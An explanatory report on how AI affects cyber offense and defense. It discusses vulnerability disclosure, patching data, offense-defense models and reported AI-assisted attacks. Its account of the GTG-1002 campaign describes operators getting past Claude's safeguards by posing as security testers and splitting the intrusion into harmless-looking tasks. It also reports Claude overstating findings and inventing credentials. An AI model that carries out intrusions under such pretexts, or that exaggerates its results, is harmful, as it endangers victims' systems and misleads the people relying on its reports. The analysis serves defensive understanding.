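# AI in Cyber Attack and Defense, and the Case for Government-Industry Cooperation

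## Software flaws, cyber operations and the agencies involved

Artificial intelligence models can be used to break into computer systems and to protect them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and help repair them. Human specialists did this work long before such models existed. They developed customs for reporting flaws, a worldwide catalog of known flaws, and channels for sharing information about attackers. Several government agencies now take part in this work.

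### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of it. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which govern the worldwide catalog of vulnerabilities, a fault with no effect on security should not count as one, but an insecure default setting should, even if the code runs as its programmers intended.

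In an invented example, a software company (the "vendor") sells a program that hospitals use to send each other large files such as scans. In March 2021 one of its programmers adds a page for administrators but forgets to make it check that visitors have logged in as administrators. The mistake lets anybody who finds the page download other people's files. The company ships the new version in June 2021, and nobody notices the mistake for more than four years. The flaw in this example is accidental, but attackers sometimes break into a vendor and plant one before the software ships.

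On January 12, 2026, an independent researcher tries the program on her own server and finds the open page. Two days later she reports it privately to the vendor and promises to publish nothing for 90 days, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC's handbook on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), bases the case for secrecy on the advantage attackers gain when a flaw is announced before anyone can act on it. The deadline guards against the vendor never fixing the flaw. Ninety days is only a custom. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) mentions it as a common term, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy. Many large vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports.

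An embargo has its own risks. CERT/CC warn that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too, and the chance of a leak grows with the length of the embargo and the number of parties who know. Suppose that a criminal group had found the same page in February and begun copying scans. The flaw would then have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before it is public and before a fix exists. Evidence of such attacks is usually a reason to cut the embargo short, but a fix still takes time. Research by Jibunoh and colleagues, which Mosk cites, found that zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects the attack. The mean is higher because some flaws stay open for far longer than is typical.

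In the invented case, no one else finds the page. The vendor's engineers reproduce the problem on January 21 and finish a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, on March 24. They test it and hold it for their regular release day, April 14, which is also the last of the 90 days. That day they publish the patch along with a notice to customers and a CVE record.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier gives a flaw a single public name, so that a hospital, a vendor and the maker of a scanning tool know they mean the same one. The non-profit MITRE launched the program in 1999 with US federal sponsorship, as MeriTalk's *CISA Unveils Roadmap to Modernize CVE Program* recounts. More than 460 organizations may issue identifiers, according to CISA (2025), the US agency that oversees the program, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. An issuer typically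 reserves a number when it accepts a report and fills in the public record at disclosure, so the vendor in this case would have held a number since January.

Issuers had added more than 67,000 CVEs to the catalog in 2026 by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year, according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026). Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is an issuer, told the magazine that some flaws get an identifier almost at once and others only after weeks or months. In April 2025 the program nearly lost its federal funding. CISA funded it for another eleven months and later promised to keep paying, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that even the program's board could not see the new contract.

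### A patch released and a patch installed

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. Attackers can read the notice and compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Attacks on a flaw can grow by several orders of magnitude once it is public, according to 2012 work by Bilge and Dumitras that Mosk cites. But of the roughly 177,000 flaws in Mosk's own data, published between January 2024 and October 2026, only about 1 percent were known to be exploited within two or three months. Defenders have difficulty telling in advance which flaws those will be.

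The hospital program is in that 1 percent. By April 17, three days after the patch came out, a criminal group has a working exploit. The outcome now depends on each customer.

| Customer | Patch available | Patch installed | Days exposed to the working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with automatic updates | April 14 | April 15 | 0 |
| Hospital that tests updates first | April 14 | May 27 | 40 |
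| Practice that has forgotten it runs the program | April 14 | Never | Still counting |

The vendor released the patch on April 14, but the most dangerous weeks for the hospital came afterwards, because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. The hospital has understandable reasons for the delay. An update can break other equipment, installing it may mean taking a server offline, and the same small team has dozens of other patches waiting.

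Its 43 days between release and installation match a real figure. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the telecommunications company, examined flaws in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which organizations have the most reason to fix. The median time to fully fix one was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent. The patching figures cover 13,000 organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Verizon's analysts think the decline occurred because the median organization had 50 percent more of these critical flaws to fix than a year earlier.

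### Espionage, crime and sabotage

Software flaws are one of several ways attackers get into systems. In Verizon's data, which run to autumn 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches, by phishing (deceptive messages) in 16 percent and by using stolen credentials in 13 percent.

Criminals want money, and their most common tool is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware was involved in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon counted. But 69 percent of the victims refused to pay, and the median ransom among those who paid was $139,875.

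Spies seek information, usually for a state, and prefer to go undetected. Espionage was a motive in about 2 percent of breaches in healthcare, 15 percent in manufacturing and 21 percent in education. These shares are probably too low, because undetected thefts are not counted.

Sabotage aims at damage or disruption. In December 2015, intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. Breach statistics are a poor measure of such attacks, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorized party, and calls an attack that stops a machine without exposing data an "incident".

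Attackers could use the open page in the hospital program for more than one of these aims. A criminal could copy the scans and threaten to publish them, and a foreign intelligence service could look for a particular official's records. With further access, a saboteur could delete scans the night before surgery. In the first hours of an intrusion, the hospital's staff may see only that an intruder is on the server, and someone who broke in to spy can later use the same access for sabotage.

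### What threat intelligence consists of

Threat intelligence is information about who attackers are, what they target, how they work and what traces they leave. The US standards body NIST (2017) includes indicators, TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), alerts, longer reports on a group and recommended settings for security tools. Indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a server that the intruders used. TTPs describe how a group behaves.

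In the invented case, the hospital's staff check their logs on June 3, a week after installing the patch, and find that somebody downloaded several thousand scans on the night of May 9. They write a record that other hospitals can use.

| Part of the record | Entry | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | CVE identifier; all versions before the April 14 release | Check whether its own server runs one of them |
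| Network indicator | 203.0.113.45, active May 9 to 11 | Search old logs for the address and block it |
| File indicator | Digital fingerprint of a remote-control program that the intruders left behind | Scan its machines for the same file |
| Behavior | Entry through the administrator page, downloads in small batches at night, then a new administrator account | Watch for the pattern, whatever address it comes from |
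| Confidence | High for the technical traces; no judgment on who did it | Decide how much weight to give each entry |
| Handling | For healthcare organizations only; not for publication | Pass it on within that limit |

Some entries in the record go out of date faster than others. Attackers can rent a new server in minutes, so the server address may be useless by the time the record goes out, but their working habits take longer to change. The record contains no patient names and need not identify the hospital.

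The record also comes too late to save the scans of the hospital that wrote it. It first helps other organizations that have not yet looked, or that the group has not yet reached. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) says that organizations which share can improve their own security as well as that of others. For the hospital, this depends on someone else sending the next record. Firms in one sector often exchange such records through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and a 2015 US law set out legal protections for those that do.

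### The agencies

Seven public or publicly supported bodies come up again and again in this field.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence for the United States, largely from communications and electronic systems, and helps secure the government's classified and military networks.
- US Cyber Command directs the American military's operations in cyberspace, both defensive and offensive, and by tradition the officer who leads it also leads the NSA.
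- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, is the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure and federal civilian networks, and it leads the CVE Program.
- The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as CyberScoop notes, has by the account in CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.
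- The UK National Cyber Security Centre, a part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organizations on defense and helps them respond to serious attacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, hacking among them.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST, tests AI models for the American government.

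### Why so much is in private hands

The vendor owned the code on the hospital's server and wrote the fix, and only the hospital could install it, so none of these bodies could have patched the server. Responsibility is divided the same way across most of the economy. In the United States, private companies run the banks, the telephone networks, the factories and most of the electricity supply. Public bodies that run their own systems, such as British state hospitals or a city waterworks, still buy most of their software from private vendors. Manufacturing accounted for 2,713 of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report.

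Knowledge of flaws is similarly distributed. In Mosk's data, individuals credited without an employer found about 53 percent of the published flaws, and other organizations or projects found 16.5 percent. The vendors' own teams are credited with 4 percent, which is surely too low because Mosk counts an internal find only where a source explicitly says so. For 27 percent, no source names a finder.

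Evidence about an attack starts in logs on the victim's machines, which belong to the victim. Specialists hired by the victim usually read them next, and sometimes its insurer does. Verizon compiles its report from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, forensics companies, insurance brokers and police forces, yet it still complains of a "culture of secrecy" that hides the details of many cases. VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a larger catalog than CISA of the flaws attackers have used. Governments do learn things that no company can, chiefly by intercepting attackers' communications, but they would still have to ask a victim, such as a hospital, what happened on its servers.

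## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in principle

The researcher who found the open page in the invented hospital program could have sold her discovery to criminals. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to exploit it or fix it, so an AI model that searches code for mistakes can help attackers or defenders. Scholars call their relative advantage, given the tools both have, the offense-defense balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, says it is still an open question how to steer this balance toward safety.

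Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for different things, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. He sees little use in deciding which side the balance favors, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way, so he asks whether and how AI will shift it. Attackers had advantages long before AI, and on this view those advantages matter only to the extent that AI enlarges or shrinks them.

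### The arguments on each side

Defenders have to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one working exploit. AI adds to this long-standing advantage for attackers by reducing the work of finding exploits, so they can search obscure programs that were never worth an expert's time.

Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. If a model writes a working exploit once in twenty tries, and the tries are independent, a criminal who runs it a hundred times has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. A hospital can't accept even a much lower failure rate from a patching tool, because one bad patch in twenty could shut down its scanners.

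Patching is slow as well, and AI speeds up only part of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that writing the fix is not the bottleneck for most systems. It cites data from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. When the team reported flaws, vendors fixed 96.9 percent of them within its 90-day deadline, counting extensions. Many attacks succeed after a patch is available but before customers install it.

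Defenders have advantages too. The vendor has the source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. An attacker often has only the finished program, unless the software is open source and anyone can read its code. The vendor can also look for flaws before release, when a fix takes little work and no customer has to install an update. Murphy and Stone cite a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that human reviewers had missed. Google found it using AI, in time for it to be fixed before release.

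Repairs also last, because once a vendor removes a flaw and customers update, every exploit for it stops working, including those held by attackers unknown to the vendor. But software keeps changing, and new features, and sometimes even security fixes, introduce new flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws per line of code, but they take no position on whether this outweighs the extra code that AI helps programmers write. They think the advantage is small for now because most of today's software predates such review.

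These arguments largely apply to different software. The case for defenders is strongest for code that a vendor has not yet released, and the case for attackers for code that already runs on thousands of machines whose owners are slow to update.

### An illustrative model of exposure

A small model with invented numbers can show how the arguments combine. Take all the flaws in some set of programs. Attackers find a share q of them. Defenders find a share p, independently, so that a flaw known to attackers is no more and no less likely than any other to be known to defenders. Defenders write a patch for everything they find, but a share u of machines remains unpatched. Exposure is then the chance that attackers can use a given flaw on a given machine:

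exposure = q[1 − p(1 − u)]

The term p(1 − u) is the chance that defenders have found the flaw and the machine has the patch. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the flaw is still open on that machine, and multiplying by q gives the chance that it is open and attackers know about it.

Suppose there are 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find 20 percent of them (p = q = 0.2), and the flaws defenders find stay open on 30 percent of machines (u = 0.3). Of the 20 flaws attackers know, defenders have found 4. The other 16 are open on every machine. The 4 count as 1.2 because they are open on only 30 percent of machines. The total is 17.2 out of 100, an exposure of 0.172.

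If both sides get a tool that finds 90 percent of the flaws, attackers know 90, of which defenders have found 81. The other 9 are open everywhere. The 81 are still open on 30 percent of machines, which counts as 24.3, so exposure is 0.333. That is nearly double the starting value, although both sides improved by the same amount. In the starting case, almost all the exposure came from flaws that defenders had missed, but now nearly three quarters of it comes from flaws they have fixed, on machines nobody has updated. Exposure falls below its starting value only if u drops to about 0.10.

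| Case | Attackers find (q) | Defenders find (p) | Unpatched machines (u) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tools on both sides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.172 |
| Strong tools on both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| Strong tools on both sides, fast patching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.171 |
| Strong tools for defenders only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.074 |
| Organization left behind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.774 |

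In the model, exposure falls by more than half, to 0.074, when only defenders have the tool. Project Glasswing, a 2026 program, gives selected defenders early access for this reason. The modeled gain disappears once attackers obtain an equal tool, unless defenders have used the head start to get patches installed.

The model leaves out a good deal, most importantly that attackers learn from published patches. If attackers turned every patch into a working exploit, exposure would be 0.22 in the starting case and 0.29 when defenders have exclusive access. Finding more flaws would then increase exposure until customers patched faster. An exploitation rate of 100 percent is an extreme assumption, since the known rate in Mosk's data is roughly 1 percent, but AI may raise that rate. Working with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an early Anthropic model, a co-author of Murphy and Stone's paper exploited several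 serious flaws within hours, using only their public descriptions and the history of changes to the code.

Many attacks also need no software flaw. Exploits opened 32 percent of the intrusions that Google's incident response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, and voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into granting access over the telephone, opened another 11 percent (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Better tools for finding flaws would not stop those calls. The model also treats all flaws as equally useful, adds no new ones, and gives defenders no chance to catch an intruder who has got in. Murphy and Stone are pessimistic overall, but they expect defenders to eventually win decisively at catching intruders, because a company can in principle watch its whole network and an intruder has to do something noticeable to reach a goal.

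### How the balance changes with investment

Economists and military theorists have studied a similar problem without AI: what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked it out for software flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The attacker can expect to hold

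A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, here meaning any flaws that only the attacker knows. Divided by N this becomes q(1 − p), the exposure formula with u set to zero.

When attackers and defenders increase their effort equally, the attacker can benefit at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them. On average, the attacker holds 1.6 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found, when each side finds two flaws, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds is new to the defender. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has few zero-days left. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive the same pattern for invasions.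 A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because the invader can go around it, as Germany did with France's Maginot Line in 1940.

The model also applies to an older dispute over whether hunting for flaws helps defenders. Eric Rescorla argued that attackers have seldom found the same flaws as defenders, so the hunt barely reduces what attackers can use. In the model, his argument holds when both sides find few flaws. If each finds 20 of 100, the defenders' work removes 4 of the attackers' 20. But if each finds 90, it removes 81 of the attackers' 90.

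Garfinkel and Dafoe treat automated discovery as an increase in effort on both sides. They expect it to help attackers first and defenders later, provided the tools eventually find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They also note that optimized tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, which favors defenders. If both sides in the exposure model found exactly the same flaws, exposure would be q × u, or 0.06 with weak tools and 0.27 with strong ones. Both figures are lower than with independent searches, but exposure still rises as the tools improve.

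Slow patching weakens the case for Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run. If 30 percent of machines stay unpatched (u = 0.3) and both sides have equal tools, exposure rises until each side finds about 71 percent of flaws, and even perfect discovery leaves it at 0.30. If at least half the machines stay unpatched, exposure never falls as discovery improves. Their result still holds for zero-days, the only flaws they set out to count. Their model covers only one round of searching. They suspect that further rounds would not change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

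### A contest between copies of one model

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to settle the question by experiment. They entered AI agents, programs that carry out a task step by step, in a hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical Linux servers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own server and break into the other team's. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The 23 matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

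The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of attempts, while the attacking agents got into the opposing server in 28.3 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 2 times in 100. But defenders often damaged the machines they were protecting, for instance by changing remote login settings that didn't need fixing. They patched a flaw and kept all services running in 23.9 percent of attempts, and also kept intruders out in 15.2 percent. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

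| Measure of success | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the opposing server | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches and keeps all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender patches, keeps all services running and suffers no intrusion | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against a built-in attacker advantage. It is some evidence, but 46 attempts are too few to establish parity. Attackers succeeded 28.3 percent of the time and defenders 23.9 percent, and the uncertainty range for that gap runs from a defender lead of about 14 points to an attacker lead of about 22. The comparison also depends heavily on how success is defined. Attackers never got in during 33 of the 46 attempts, but an untouched server counted as fully defended only if its agent had also patched something and kept the services up.

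Conditions in the contest differed from those in a company, and several helped the defenders. The defending agents started with full administrator access, while the attacking agents had only an address. Fifteen minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. Patches took effect as soon as the agent made them, so, as Balassone and colleagues acknowledge, the contest lacked the slow installation that is central to the argument that AI favors attackers. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. The two lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the test, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders.

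### Organizations that fall behind

An average over all defenders can hide large differences between them. Murphy and Stone contrast "leading-edge" organizations such as Google, which are willing and able to pay for new defenses, with "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software, have too few security staff and patch late. They think the second group is much larger. In a British government survey they cite, 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

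Such firms have mostly stayed safe because skilled attackers were scarce. An intrusion needed trained people at many stages, there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, and the threat of arrest deterred some of those people. AI weakens each of these protections. It replaces some of the skilled labor, helps beginners learn, and may remove the habits and reused tools that investigators use to recognize a group.

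To illustrate the effect on costs with invented figures, suppose an attack on a small clinic brings in $5,000 on average. No criminal would spend $20,000 worth of expert time on it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its defenses haven't changed.

The breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, shows how a large firm can leave a known flaw unpatched. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a component for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers entered through that application on May 13 and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax shut it down on July 30. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI could have found the forgotten application by automatically keeping an inventory of the company's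 software. But auditors had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching years earlier, and Equifax had not finished the work.

Lagging firms do benefit somewhat from others' progress. When a large vendor uses AI to find and fix flaws, its customers receive the patches. Inventory and monitoring tools spread more slowly because each company has to fit them to its own network. Some patches also have to go through several companies. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, owners of industrial control systems waited weeks for manufacturers to pass on the fix, and never received it if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

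For this reason, the exposure of 0.774 in the table fits only some of these organizations. It applies to software that no defender searches well for flaws, such as a program a hospital commissioned twenty years ago. The vendor of a mainstream product does the searching, so p can be high even for a badly run customer, whose problem is installing patches. If p and q were both 0.9 and 70 percent of that customer's machines were unpatched, its exposure would be 0.657.

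Murphy and Stone argue that companies should spend more on prevention even if an occasional breach would cost them less, because much of the damage falls on other people. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through machines that lacked a two-month-old Windows patch, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, while the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Waiting for an attack before investing is also risky if many firms are hit at once, because they would compete for the same few specialists, and repairing old systems can take years. The argument is weaker on timing, because the dramatic near-term increase in attacks that Murphy and Stone predicted in August 2025 assumed that criminals would have capable models that would assist them.

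### Measured times to exploitation and patching

Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began using a flaw an average of a week before its patch came out (Kutscher). The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Breaker Rolfe (2024) gives five days for 2023, down from 32.

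The mean can be negative even if attackers exploit some flaws only after the patches appear. For example, if they use two flaws 30 days before the patches and a third 39 days after, the mean is minus seven days. The mean also falls when zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws, even if attackers have become no faster at turning published patches into exploits. In 2023, 70 percent of the exploited flaws were first used as zero-days, up from 62 percent in the previous two years. The trend is therefore poor evidence that AI has helped attackers turn patches into exploits faster. It also does not cover the great majority of flaws, which attackers are not known to have used.

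The newest figure for defenders is still Verizon's 43-day median for fixing known exploited flaws, which covers the year to October 2025. Over the same year, the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose from 20 to 31 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Adding Mandiant's seven days to Verizon's 43 would not give the length of a typical exposure, because Mandiant's figure is a mean, Verizon's is a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. Verizon also found that only 26 percent of flaws were fully fixed, which suggests that a u of 0.3 may be optimistic. That figure can't be used to replace the 0.3, though, because an organization with even one unpatched machine has not fully fixed the flaw.

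Faster patching can protect against later attacks that exploit a zero-day, though not the first ones. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before patches arrived in July 2025, and that three more did so afterwards.

According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organizations failing to keep up with patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Both companies' data end in 2025, so they do not reflect the effect of the stronger models released in 2026.

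## Attacks carried out with AI: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic reported that its model Claude carried out most of an espionage campaign in 2025. In mid-September, its staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs, run them and act on the results. They traced it to spies who were trying to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

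Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people it catches misusing AI. A shorter summary on Anthropic's website expresses "high confidence" in the attribution, but neither document gives the evidence.

### What Claude did and what people decided

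The operators built a control program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. They connected Claude to security tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Picked the organizations |
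| Surveying networks | Listed systems and services at several targets at once | Set the task |
| Getting in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploit code | Approved the move from testing to a real break-in |
| Moving further inside | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
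| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Apparently handed access to other teams for longer-term spying |

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. For a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates, from the volume and pace of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If "campaign" means the operation against one target, 30 targets would have required at most 120 to 180 decisions, and probably far fewer, because most of the break-ins failed. The percentage measures Claude's share of the work, but people chose the targets and approved each serious escalation. Anthropic's description of a large attack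 "executed without substantial human intervention" is therefore fair about the labor but understates how much control people had.

### How Anthropic noticed and whom it told

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm that was testing defenses, and each small job looked harmless. This let them start the campaign, but its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

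Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate", and coordinated with authorities. The company has not named the victims or said which authorities it told. It published its account on November 13, 2025, about two months after it first detected the campaign, so organizations that were neither victims nor partners waited until then for this information.

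### Objections from security researchers

Many security specialists disliked the report because it contained almost nothing they could use. Threat reports normally list indicators, such as the server addresses in the invented hospital's record, but this one had none. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn about the missing indicators and said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

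Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. This answers part of the complaint, because those partners could search their logs for the indicators. A hospital without an agreement still could not do so, and outside researchers could not check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks at all.

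Anthropic agrees with Beaumont that the tools were ordinary. Beaumont concludes that existing defenses can already recognize such attacks, while Anthropic concludes that others will copy this one, because a group can now run a large operation without special malware. Both can be right, because a detection method protects only the organizations that have installed it and watch its alerts. The low success rate offers some support for Beaumont, although Anthropic does not say how many attempts the targets' defenses stopped and how many ended when it banned the accounts.

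Claude's output was also unreliable. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It produced credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller for some tasks than for others. An attacker can test a password by trying to log in, at the risk of alerting the victim, but may need an expert to tell whether a stolen document is valuable.

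Anthropic's web summary at first mistakenly gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person to have typed each instruction, so the claim that the attack was automated still holds. However, the speed is not evidence that the work was done well.

### A criminal exploit that Google attributes to AI

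GTG-1002 showed that a model could do the routine work of an intrusion. Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 11, 2026) reported that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to break into many systems at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The attackers still needed a valid username and password for each system.

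Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which has since patched it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google's analysts think their discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not believe they used its own model, Gemini. It did not see their conversations with a model. It inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained long teaching-style explanations, tidy textbook formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw. These traces are good evidence that a model helped write the exploit but weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, since a person could have discovered the flaw and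 asked a model to write the code.

The type of flaw gives some further support to the idea that AI found it. A programmer had written an exception into the login check that trusted something it shouldn't have. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and mishandled data, and this flaw caused neither. The open page in the invented hospital program was a similar mistake. Google's analysts think frontier models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can compare what the code does with what its author apparently meant. Human reviewers also find these flaws, so the type alone can't establish that AI found this one.

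### Attacks that AI made faster or cheaper

Most cases reported since then involve familiar methods at higher speed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts a case Google described in September 2026, in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours and collected thousands of them. The criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions for AI agents.

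Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes similar attacks. In one, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic suspects they have links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In another theft, the same criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

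Speed matters most after a patch comes out. On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found a system built to turn patches into exploits, which its analysts call exploit_agent. The system compares a program's code before and after an update, tries to work out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it, with no person involved. Google had not previously seen attackers automate the whole sequence.

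TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, goes further than the evidence supports. Google found exploit_agent on a server that also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google has not shown that the thieves got in using an exploit the system wrote. Google also has not said how many organizations were affected. Its analysts add that such systems currently give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch on a well-monitored network.

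A case from August 2026 suggests that customers may have little time to protect themselves. Four days after two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a printer management program, an attacker began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations. TechRadar reports that the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile the target list. The hospital in the invented case would have been vulnerable to this campaign for more than five weeks.

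The security firm CrowdStrike studied four previously unreported groups that used AI in attacks between May and August 2026. The groups targeted common weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. None relied on new techniques or unknown flaws, and almost all the models they used were older versions, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks*. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, also says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly pursue "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

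### Attacks that AI may have made possible

An attack that any skilled team could carry out may still be beyond a particular person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Without AI, this person would presumably have had to buy the ransomware or learn to write it.

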